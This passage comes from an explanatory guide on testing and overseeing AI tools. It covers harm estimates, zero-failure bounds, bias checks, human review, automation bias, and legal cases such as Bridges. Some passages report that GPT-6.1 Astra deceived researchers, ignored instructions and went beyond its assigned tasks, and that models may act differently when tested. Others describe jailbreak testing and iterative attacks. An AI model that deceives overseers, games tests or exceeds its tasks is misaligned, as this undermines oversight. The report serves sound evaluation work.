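Before it added the search, the council had N = 20,000 summaries a year and r = 1/400, which gives 50 omissions. Social workers open the original notes only one time in ten, so even if they always spot the omission when they look, c is 0.1 and 45 omissions get through. If one in 15 of those leads a social worker to overlook a child in danger, the council should expect three children a year to be overlooked.

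The council can get r from the test and use the logs to help estimate c, but its figure for h is often little better than a guess. It should therefore show the director a range of results. If h could be anywhere from one in 50 to one in five, the result ranges from about one child a year to nine. For smaller harms, such as wasted hours, the council can multiply the result by a cost and compare hazards in money.

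A rate of harm should be multiplied by the number of uses of the kind it was measured on. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 5 per cent of prompts about self-harm, and one conversation in 500 includes such a prompt. Of 10,000 conversations a month, about 20 would include one. The 5 per cent rate applies only to those 20, so the chatbot would give about one harmful answer a month.

### No failures in 300 trials

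Often a test finds no harmful failures at all, and a supplier may be tempted to report a rate of zero. But a tool that fails rarely can easily get through a few hundred trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean test at least 5 per cent of the time is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

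If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1 per cent, so at 10,000 uses a month the test can't rule out about 100 failures a month. The true number may be much lower, or even zero. The organisation would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to one failure a month. A single failure in the original 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent, or 160 failures a month.

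The rule assumes several things, above all that the trials resemble real use. Testing a system on 300 tidy notes reveals little about how it will handle notes typed in a car park. Ghosh and colleagues' checklist of ways a benchmark can go wrong records that MLCommons had not compared its prompts with those from a system in real use. The trials must also be independent, and 300 notes from 20 families are not. The system must stay the same after the test, so an update to the model weakens the result. The grader must also recognise failures. If it misses three in ten, the bound rises from 1 per cent to about 1.4 per cent.

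A random sample of all cases is also a poor way to look for a hazard that can arise in only a few of them. If 5 per cent of the council's summaries cover notes that report violence, a random 300 will include about 15 of them. If the tool makes no omissions in those 15, it could still be missing up to 18 per cent of such reports. The council could instead pick 300 sets of notes at random from those that report violence. If the tool then misses none, the upper bound is 1 per cent of about 1,000 such summaries a year, or ten omissions. If it missed none in 300 drawn from all the council's notes, the upper bound would be about 200.

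### Averages that hide a group

A low average can hide a high error rate for one group of people. Imagine that the council checks 1,000 reports of violence and the tool misses 30, or 3 per cent, against a limit of 4. Of the 900 reports that families made in English, it missed 18, or 2 per cent. It missed 12 of the 100 that came through an interpreter. Children in those families are six times as likely to have a report go missing, yet the tool passes. The average looks fine because nine out of ten reports come from the group for which the tool works well. (AILuminate's overall grade can hide a weakness in the same way, since a system with violations in 12 per cent of answers in one category and none in the other eleven would average 1 per cent.)

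Because error rates can differ between groups, testers should calculate them separately for each group and set a limit for each before testing. The figures for each group should also separate misses from false alarms. In an example from Stanford HAI, a bank would compare approval rates and error rates across groups of customers before launching a credit-scoring model. Error rates in face matching by UK police, which a later section covers, also differ between groups.

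Small groups need more test items than their share of the population suggests. If only 30 of 300 clean trials involve an interpreter, the upper bound on the risk of harm for families who need one is nearly 10 per cent, and lowering it to 1 per cent takes 300 clean trials from that group alone. An organisation that compares 20 groups should also expect one or two to look bad by chance, so it should repeat the test on fresh cases before concluding that the tool treats a group worse. If the apparent harm is serious, it shouldn't wait for those results before acting.

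### The trouble with multiplying ranks

Many organisations summarise risk in a matrix. They rank each hazard from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and severity, multiply the two, and colour the result green, amber or red. A matrix is useful at the start, when there are few data, because it makes people discuss every hazard and helps them decide what to test first and who is senior enough to sign off each risk.

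The multiplication is harder to defend, because ranks only give an order. A severity of 4 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 2, so multiplying ranks can put hazards in the wrong order. For example, a muddled summary that delays help for a family might have likelihood 2 and severity 3, for a score of 6, while a missed report that ends in a child's death might have likelihood 1 and severity 5, for a score of 5. If each step on either scale stands for a tenfold increase, as it roughly does when the ranks run from "once in ten years" to "once a year" and so on, the death is ten times less likely but a hundred times worse. Its expected harm is then ten times greater, even though the matrix ranks it lower.

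Wide bands also distort the scores. If "likely" covers 1 to 10 per cent, a safeguard that cuts a failure rate from 9 per cent to 2 per cent doesn't change the score, while one that cuts it from 1.1 per cent to 0.9 per cent may turn a red square amber. A team can also avoid a red rating by splitting one hazard into three rarer ones, each rated amber.

Defenders of the matrix can rightly say that, where nobody has any data, an invented probability with two decimal places is no better than "unlikely". That is no reason to keep the ranks once a test has produced a count. A sensible compromise is to write down what each square of the matrix requires, without multiplying ranks, and to send every hazard that could kill someone to the most senior decision-maker, however unlikely it is.

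### Accepting the residual risk

Whoever accepts the residual risk needs the power to refuse it. In the council's case, that person is the director of children's services. It shouldn't be the project manager, because they have a launch date to meet. Stanford HAI gives the example of a platform that designates an accountable owner for a high-risk system, sets harm thresholds and records who may approve a release.

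The director should see the expected number of failures, the upper bound and the figures for the worst-served group, next to the same figures for summaries that staff write by hand. Rejecting the tool also causes harm if staff miss more reports than the tool does. The total number of incidents matters as well as the number for each hazard, because ten hazards that each seem acceptable at five incidents a year add up to 50.

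The signed record should give the system's version, the safeguards the estimate depends on, and the events that would reopen the decision. For example, the director might accept up to ten omissions a year, provided the search stays switched on, and require the council to suspend the tool if staff find three in a month. The record should also include the director's reasons, because the children who bear this risk have no say in it.

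### What risk tests tend to miss

A test can only find hazards that someone has listed. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that AILuminate leaves out bias, inaccurate medical advice and any hazard that emerges over a long conversation. Agents that can send emails or change records also create hazards unrelated to offensive text, but a benchmark for agents was still in development in 2026.

Deliberate misuse is harder to measure because attackers don't pick prompts at random. MLCommons' draft benchmark tests resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a system's safeguards. Of 39 unnamed systems, 35 got a lower grade under attack than in the ordinary test, six of them by two grades, and none did better than "Good". These attacks were fixed in advance. In an early study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the testing company PRISM Eval instead improved its prompts step by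 step against a particular model, and their success rate rose from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five steps. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to such attacks, because 300 failures don't limit what the next attacker can do, especially one who has learned from them. It is more informative to report how skilled the testers were and how long they needed to break the system. According to a forthcoming international standard quoted by MLCommons, jailbreaks "cannot be completely prevented", so an organisation also has to limit the damage a successful one could do.

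Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. A language model could do something similar without being programmed to. If the test prompts look artificial, it may respond more cautiously than it would at work. The best check is to have experts read a random sample of live output and compare its failure rate with the test's. If the live rate is clearly worse, the council should pause the tool before investigating whether the model recognised the test or the test notes were too easy.

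Finally, Eriksson and colleagues warned that safety scores can partly measure general ability, which can mislead in either direction. When MLCommons tested prompts that combined images and text, such as a picture of a bleach bottle with the question "Should I drink this?", some freely available models seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the request. A more capable model might understand a dangerous request and comply. Scores near the top may also barely distinguish between models. Stanford HAI found that most models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, another public suite of tests. A buyer can reduce the problem by comparing models of similar ability and checking whether a model refused a request because it recognised the danger.

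### Why imperfect tests are still worth running

The French edition of the AILuminate results warns that its tests "only have negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result is good evidence of a problem but a good result is only weak evidence of safety. Critics can fairly say that few people read such warnings and that a good grade will reassure buyers more than it should, which is a reason not to use the test as a certificate. The test can still catch failures that people already know about, and it is cheap enough to repeat after every update. In the English results, Mistral Large scored "Fair" on its own and "Good" with a filter on its output, so the test exposed a weakness and showed that the filter helped.

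GPT-6.1 Astra is an unusually public case of a bad test result stopping a release. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a similar account in the New York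 Times.

The standard clearly had some force, since OpenAI gave up a model that was supposed to be much better at working without human help. The tests also caught the model even though it reportedly tried to deceive the people running them. They can't show whether it deceived them successfully on other occasions, or whether other models have done so. And OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself, so the episode is better evidence that the company will enforce its standard than that the standard is high enough. (METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, covered later, is an attempt to check such a judgement from outside.)

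## Giving users responsibility and checking that they can carry it

The council's estimate of harm depended partly on how many of the tool's errors social workers catch. Many organisations rely on users in this way and then hold them responsible for the errors they miss. This is fair only if users had a realistic chance of catching those errors.

### What a user needs

Suppose a summary leaves out a child's report of violence, the social worker doesn't notice, and the child comes to harm. The manual says to check every summary against the notes, but the social worker is answerable for the outcome only if six conditions hold.

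| Condition | What it means for the social worker | Evidence that it held |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Knows which facts to check and which decisions to make without the tool | A written role that the worker has agreed to |
| Training | Has practised on summaries containing the tool's typical errors | Results of the practice, not only attendance |
| Time | Has enough minutes before each visit to open the notes | Caseloads and working hours |
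| Information | Can see the original notes and knows what the tool tends to miss | The screen as it looked that day, and the list of known faults |
| Authority | May disregard the summary without asking anyone | The written rule, and cases in which staff used it |
| Log | Leaves a trace of what they saw and decided | The summary, the notes opened, the decision and the times |

Time is the condition that organisations most easily lose. At six minutes a check, 20,000 summaries take 2,000 hours a year, which is more than one full-time job. If the council bought the tool to save preparation time and has already filled that time with extra visits, nobody has those hours. (The AI Act's oversight duty doesn't mention time.)

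Users can also have formal authority to overrule a tool but little incentive to do so. If a social worker has to write a justification for departing from the tool but not for following it, following it is easier. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, wrote in a June 2026 consultation that overseers need "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene".

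The log protects both sides. Without it, nobody can establish whether the tool left the report out or the social worker overlooked it.

### The user, the manager and the provider

The social worker answers for making the checks that their role, training and time allowed. The director who authorised the tool answers for the decision to use it, the evidence behind that decision and the six conditions. The provider answers for the design, the accuracy it declared and telling customers about faults it knows of.

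More than one of them can be at fault for the same omission. If the provider knew that the tool skips forwarded emails and didn't say so, most of the fault is the provider's. If the provider warned the council but the director didn't pass the warning on, the director has to explain why. The social worker is at fault if they knew about the problem and had time to open the email but didn't.

The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025), guidance for UK police, divides responsibility in a similar way. Chief constables are accountable for the technologies they buy and authorise, including their safety. Officers keep their own duties under the law and the code of ethics, and must use professional judgement to decide when to depart from the AI's recommendations. Under the guidance, forces should also give users a way to raise concerns, which matters because a user may notice a recurring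 fault long before the manager does.

### What courts have decided

Courts have been strict with professionals who could easily have checked an AI tool's output. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and then stood by those cases when challenged. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

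The High Court in London went further in June 2025, when it heard two such cases together, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*. In *Al-Haroun*, the solicitor had relied on research that the client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court said that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, and that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to ensure this happens. It said that in future cases it would ask whether those leaders had done so.

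These lawyers met most of the six conditions. Looking up a case takes minutes, they had the training and authority to do it, and the filed document was itself a record. Few AI users are in such a good position, so the rulings are a poor guide to the liability of a clerk who has one minute to review a risk score.

Deployers have had little success blaming the software. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The decision doesn't bind other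 courts, but its reasoning would apply to many businesses.

The position of providers is less settled. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the maker of recruitment software for discrimination. A federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that the company could count as an agent of the employers who used its software, so the claim could go ahead. The judge did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

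### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control, while the technology and the people behind it keep their reputation. The operator protects the system much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Early headlines blamed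 human error. The presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", but it also found systemic problems and recommended better control-room design.

Elish also discusses the Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, had been streaming a television show on a phone. US accident investigators named that distraction as the main cause, but also faulted Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and not guarding against the inattention that sets in when automation usually works. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

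The operators made serious mistakes in both cases, and Elish doesn't deny it. The accidents show how an organisation can assign a person to watch a system without making it likely that the person will notice a failure, but a few famous cases can't establish how often operators take an unfair share of the blame.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. They also let agencies and suppliers shift the blame for harm onto frontline staff. Where a rule covers only fully automated decisions, an agency may even be able to escape it by adding a reviewer who approves everything.

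In *State v. Loomis* (2016), which Green discusses, Wisconsin's Supreme Court relied on such oversight. It let judges consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score at sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. The court trusted judges to use their discretion, but had no test showing that judges who read the warnings give the score the right weight. UK police chiefs have made a similar assumption. According to CENTRIC, their covenant on AI requires a human to make the final decision whenever a system affects the public.

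Before adopting an algorithm, agencies would have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit both to public review under Green's proposal. This would still allow human oversight that has passed a test, so Green and defenders of human oversight disagree largely about how often it would pass.

### How often people follow bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls a study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of it. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

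| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong. The readers were not using a real product on real patients, and few hospitals would buy one that erred in 12 cases out of 40, so the percentages don't carry over to practice. But the drop in accuracy was large enough to make it hard to assume that an expert will notice a wrong suggestion.

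*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, while wrong advice made them worse than they were with no advice. Juniors and non-specialists were more likely to accept wrong output, and people defer more when an answer is hard to verify. Explanations do not reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports the same effect with language models, citing a randomised trial in which physicians followed a model's diagnostic reasoning even when it was wrong.

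Evidence from real clinics is less alarming but harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot assisted with some consultations. The researchers could not distinguish physicians' notes from those consultations from their notes on the others, and took this as compelling evidence that the physicians had not simply adopted the chatbot's content. But the notes would also look alike if the physicians had ignored the chatbot, or if it had mostly agreed with them. The comparison doesn't show how physicians would have responded to a serious error by the chatbot.

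People can also make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with a language model had a median score of 76 per cent on written cases and those without it scored 74 per cent. The difference was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites more recent work suggesting that the benefits may be larger when physicians are trained in AI or when the workflow makes them collaborate with the model. An organisation therefore has to measure the tool and its users together, because results for either alone are a poor guide to their combined performance.

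### The Oxford study of medical advice

The best-known measurement of that kind comes from researchers led by Andrew Bean and Adam Mahdi at the University of Oxford, who tested whether language models help members of the public decide what to do about symptoms. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK and used ten medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out. They randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine. Participants had to name the likely condition and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

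Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) gives the main results. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group did at least as well as the people who used chatbots. It identified conditions more often, over 40 per cent of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

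The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to stem from users, who left out important symptoms or gave too little detail. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came, and the model suggested indigestion instead of gallstones. Small changes in wording also changed the advice. Two people described symptoms of the same condition, bleeding around the brain, to GPT-4o. It told the one who reported a sudden "worst headache ever" to seek emergency care and the one who reported a "terrible headache" to rest in a dark room.

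The models also made mistakes, and the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that users struggled to separate good suggestions from bad ones in the same answer. Few of these users could fairly be held responsible for the result, because they didn't know which facts the model needed and had no independent way to check what it told them. Bean therefore makes chatbots responsible for asking follow-up questions, as doctors do.

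The models were state of the art in late 2024 but several generations behind by the end of 2026. OpenAI told the New York Times, in an article carried by The Star, that it had retired the version tested and that its current models were much better on health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. The participants were also acting out invented illnesses, and might describe their own symptoms differently. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about today's chatbots. The study's design is still worth copying, because testing the models alone would have missed most of the problem.

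A much larger study supports Bean's remedy. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 people to five versions of a Google chatbot in the Fitbit app. One version let the user lead the conversation, while the other four interviewed the user before listing possible diagnoses. The interviewing versions were on average 27.57 per cent more accurate, where accuracy meant including the right diagnosis in the top five. The improvement came from the instructions, since all five versions used the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

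Google was testing its own system, and only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis to compare with the chatbot's. The study measured whether the chatbot's list was right but did not test whether people then did the right thing, which would take another trial like Oxford's.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

The most direct way to test human reviewers is to plant errors in what they review and count how many they catch. Airports do this with baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

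Suppose a system errs in 400 of 10,000 cases. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors, they correct 240 and let 160 through. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier formula for expected harm, but the test measures the share of errors that reviewers catch, which the council previously had to estimate from its logs. If the organisation can accept at most 80 missed errors, reviewers have to catch at least 80 per cent of the 400. This is the pass mark, so the manager should sign it before the test.

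Reviewers also change outputs that were right. If they wrongly alter 2 per cent of the 9,600 correct cases, they introduce 192 new errors. With the 160 they missed, that makes 352, only 48 fewer than the 400 the system made alone. At 2.5 per cent, they would introduce 240 errors, as many as they corrected. The test therefore also has to measure how often reviewers change correct outputs.

An overall catch rate can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 250 of the 400 errors are visible on the page, such as a wrong name, and the other 150 are omissions. Reviewers could catch 84 per cent of the visible errors and only 20 per cent of the omissions, and the overall rate would still be 60 per cent. Of the 160 errors that get through, 120 would be omissions.

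The council could run such a test in the following way.

1. Collect real errors from earlier tests and write planted ones that resemble them, including some that could lead to serious harm.
2. Tell staff that tests will happen and what the council will do with the results, but not which summaries contain planted errors.
3. Mix the planted errors into ordinary work at roughly the rate at which real ones occur. People tend to miss more of what they seldom see, so a batch full of errors would make them look more vigilant than they are.
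4. Have a supervisor correct every planted error that the social worker missed before the visit takes place.
5. Count the catches by type of error, and compare staff who use the tool with staff who prepare by hand.

If staff catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the 95 per cent interval for their true catch rate is about 50 to 69 per cent. At those rates, staff would miss roughly 124 to 199 of the system's 400 errors. The council could plant more errors to narrow the range, but too many would waste staff time and make the test easy to recognise.

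When the catch rate is too low, adding a second reviewer may help less than expected. If two reviewers each miss 40 per cent of errors independently, both will miss 16 per cent, or 64 errors in 400. In practice, reviewers tend to overlook the same things, especially omissions, so more than 64 errors would probably get through. Improving the tool so that it makes only 200 errors would cut the number that gets through to 80, even with a single reviewer who still misses 40 per cent.

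The results also help the director decide who is at fault when something goes wrong. If nearly everyone misses the same planted omission, it would be unfair to discipline the one social worker whose case ended badly, and the director should change the screen, the workload or the tool. If one person repeatedly misses errors that colleagues catch under the same conditions, that person needs more training or a different role.

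### What override rates and review times show

Planting errors takes effort, so organisations often count overrides instead, meaning the cases in which a reviewer rejects or changes the system's output. In the example above, reviewers changed 240 wrong outputs and 192 right ones, an override rate of 4.3 per cent, but missed 160 errors. A manager who knew that the system errs in 4 per cent of cases might see the similar override rate and wrongly think the reviewers were catching nearly every error.

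A low override rate is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking. Changes over time and differences between reviewers are more informative. If the rate falls from 4 per cent to 1 per cent while the tool and the cases stay the same, reviewers have probably stopped looking closely. If two reviewers get randomly assigned cases and one overrides ten times as often, at least one of them is probably judging badly. The Financial Stability Board recommends tracking overrides and analysing their patterns, separately assessing whether overseers are effective, and rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight.

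A very short review time can prove that a check did not happen, because nobody can compare a summary with 60 pages of notes in eight seconds. A long review time proves much less, because the file may have been open while the reviewer was on the phone. Review times are most useful for checking whether the manager planned enough time for the work. If an organisation pays for 200 hours to review 10,000 cases, each case gets 72 seconds, so a log full of short reviews shows that staff kept to the time they were given.

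### Financial regulators and the human in the loop

A "human in the loop" approves every decision before it takes effect. In 2026 financial regulators began to openly doubt whether this can work for AI agents, which may take many actions in the time a person needs to read about one. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that Bank of England and Financial Stability Board executives suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more. In June the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". Seers (2026) reports that the Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across a market if faulty models caused a meltdown.

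Some banks and insurers had already made a similar point at roundtables in late 2025. According to the Bank of England's (2026) summary, several participants wanted risk management to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what systems can do. The practical problem is real, but their view deserves some caution because these firms would benefit from lighter review.

The Financial Stability Board still considers human approval of every decision suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. For other uses, it describes a "human on the loop", who steps in only periodically or when needed, such as when the system reports low confidence or a customer becomes frustrated. It also describes using AI to help people monitor AI.

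These arrangements change what each person can be held accountable for. Someone who supervises an agent can fairly be held accountable for how they responded to an alert, but not for thousands of actions they never saw. The manager is accountable for the limits on the agent, the rules that trigger alerts and the number of alerts each person has to handle.

The organisation can test this kind of oversight with planted errors too, but it has to test the monitoring software and the supervisor together. If the software flags 80 per cent of an agent's harmful actions and the supervisor stops 60 per cent of those, together they stop only 48 per cent. Speed also matters, because a supervisor who correctly rejects a payment ten minutes after the agent has sent it is too late to stop it.

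## Legal and ethical review

Tests can show how often a tool fails and how many of its mistakes staff catch. Lawyers and ethical reviewers then rely on these results to decide whether the organisation may use the tool and whether it should. A good reviewer will often ask the testers for a figure that nobody had thought to collect.

### What lawyers need from the tests

A public body needs a legal power for what it plans to do. If the plan also interferes with a right under the European Convention on Human Rights, such as the right to private life in Article 8, the interference must be "in accordance with the law". British courts take this to mean that published rules must let people foresee roughly how officials will act and prevent officials from acting arbitrarily. To assess this, the lawyer needs the statement of purpose and the policy on who may use the system, on whom and where, rather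 than accuracy tests.

The interference must also be proportionate, and that depends much more on tests. Courts ask whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure is rationally connected to the aim, whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough, and whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. A tool that doesn't work fails on the second point. The third requires a comparison with a less intrusive option, so the council's lawyer might ask whether the case-note summaries get worse if the tool has no access to families' health records.

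UK and EU law also require a data protection impact assessment before an organisation uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment sets out those risks and the measures that will reduce them. Under the equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, British public authorities must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity.

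Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Before first using most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, these deployers must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Deployers send the results to the national authority and can build on their data protection assessment. The article doesn't set a minimum standard for the results or forbid deployers to use the system after a bad one.

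A reviewer's question is easiest to answer once someone has turned it into a test.

| Reviewer's question | What the testers have to find out |
|---|---|
| Does the tool achieve its aim? | How it does on real cases against the comparator |
| Would something less intrusive do? | How a simpler tool, or the same tool with less data, does on those cases |
| Does it serve some groups worse? | Misses and false alarms in each group, and how many people they tested in each |
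| Will staff catch its mistakes? | The share of planted errors that staff catch |
| Does it delete data on time? | Whether they can still retrieve a record after the deadline |

### Bridges v South Wales Police

The leading British case on such reviews, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (Court of Appeal, 2020), concerned a police trial of live face recognition. Cameras on a van or a pole filmed everyone who passed, and software compared each face with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. If the similarity score exceeded a set threshold, the software raised an alert, and an officer compared the two images before anyone acted. The system immediately deleted the facial data of people who matched nobody. South Wales Police used it about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces.

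Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, said police facial recognition cameras had scanned him twice. In December 2017 he was on a busy shopping street where the police were looking for 919 people. The software produced ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and officers made two arrests. In March 2018 he was protesting outside a defence exhibition, where the software correctly identified a woman who had made a false bomb report the year before. The police could not check whether they had scanned Bridges, because the system would have deleted the data, but they accepted that he could sue.

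Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of automated facial recognition and lost in the High Court in 2019. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of five grounds. Tomlinson (2020), in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, calls this the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

The force's rules left too much to individual officers. One document allowed a watchlist to include "other persons where intelligence is required", which in the court's view could cover anyone of interest to the police. The only information in the documents about where the cameras could go was that the force had tried them at all types of event. The force's use of the cameras was therefore not in accordance with the law.

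The data protection assessment therefore failed. It was based on the assumption that the trial complied with Article 8, so it did not address the risks of giving officers so much discretion. The third successful ground was the equality duty.

Bridges lost on proportionality. He argued that the court should weigh the intrusion on everyone the cameras had scanned. The judges replied that the effect on each person was negligible, and that a very slight impact "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected". They also said that his claim concerned two particular deployments, and that it may be right to count everyone when somebody challenges a general policy. A force planning permanent cameras across a city therefore can't safely rely on this part of the ruling. (The remaining ground, about a policy document, failed because the regulator had not yet published guidance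 on what the document should contain.)

The court made a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, and both sides agreed that no other remedy was necessary.

### A duty to look for bias

Bridges complained that the police had never found out whether the software was biased, though he did not claim that it was. The High Court had seen "an air of unreality" in this complaint because nobody had produced firm evidence of bias. The Court of Appeal thought this reasoning was backwards, because the duty exists to stop authorities from overlooking what they ought to know.

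The force pointed out that an officer checked every match. The judges answered that people also misidentify faces, and that checking individual matches doesn't reveal whether the software is biased.

A police officer, Dominic Edgell, had also looked at 290 alerts and concluded that there was no bias.

| | Alerts | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 (34%) | 124 (66%) |
| Women | 102 | 18 (18%) | 84 (82%) |

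Many of the false alerts for women came from two people on the watchlists whose faces were so ordinary that the software kept mistaking others in the crowd for them. Of the 208 false alerts, 98.5 per cent concerned people Edgell classed as "white north European".

These are the wrong statistics because they leave out everyone who walked past without setting off an alert. If 100,000 people passed the cameras, half of them women, the software would have wrongly flagged 1.7 of every 1,000 women and 2.5 of every 1,000 men. If only 20,000 were women, the rates would have been 4.2 for women and 1.6 for men. The same alerts could therefore mean that the software was worse for men or much worse for women. About three false alerts concerned people in any other ethnic group, which is too few to show anything.

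The force could not have collected the missing figures on the street, because the deletion of unmatched faces was itself a privacy safeguard. But the court said that the software might still have a bias, and that someone needed to test for it. A tester can do so by sending volunteers of known sex and ethnicity past the cameras and counting the errors in each group. (British police later commissioned tests along these lines, which a later section covers.)

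The supplier's evidence did not help the force either. An employee stated that the training data held roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but the company would not release the details because they were commercially sensitive. The judges found this understandable but held that a public authority can't discharge its own duty by relying on evidence the supplier keeps secret. They also noted that the force had obtained the statement only after Bridges sued. A buyer can avoid this problem with a contractual right to independent testing of the software, which doesn't require the supplier to hand over its training data.

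It also did not matter that the deployment was a trial. The court said that getting the information is, if anything, more important before or during a trial.

The duty requires only reasonable steps, and it governs how an authority makes a decision rather than the outcome. An authority that tests properly, finds a gap between groups and considers it seriously may still go ahead without breaching section 149, although it could then breach the separate ban on discrimination. South Wales Police breached the duty because it had not tried to find out whether the software was biased, even though nobody had shown that it was.

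### What a lawful policy leaves open

London's Metropolitan Police adopted a revised policy on live face recognition in September 2024. It limits the cameras to crime or missing-person hotspots, protective security operations, and places where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires a proportionality assessment for every deployment. Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy. The High Court upheld it in April 2026, holding that it had cured the faults identified in *Bridges* (*Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*, 2026). *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported that an appeal was planned.

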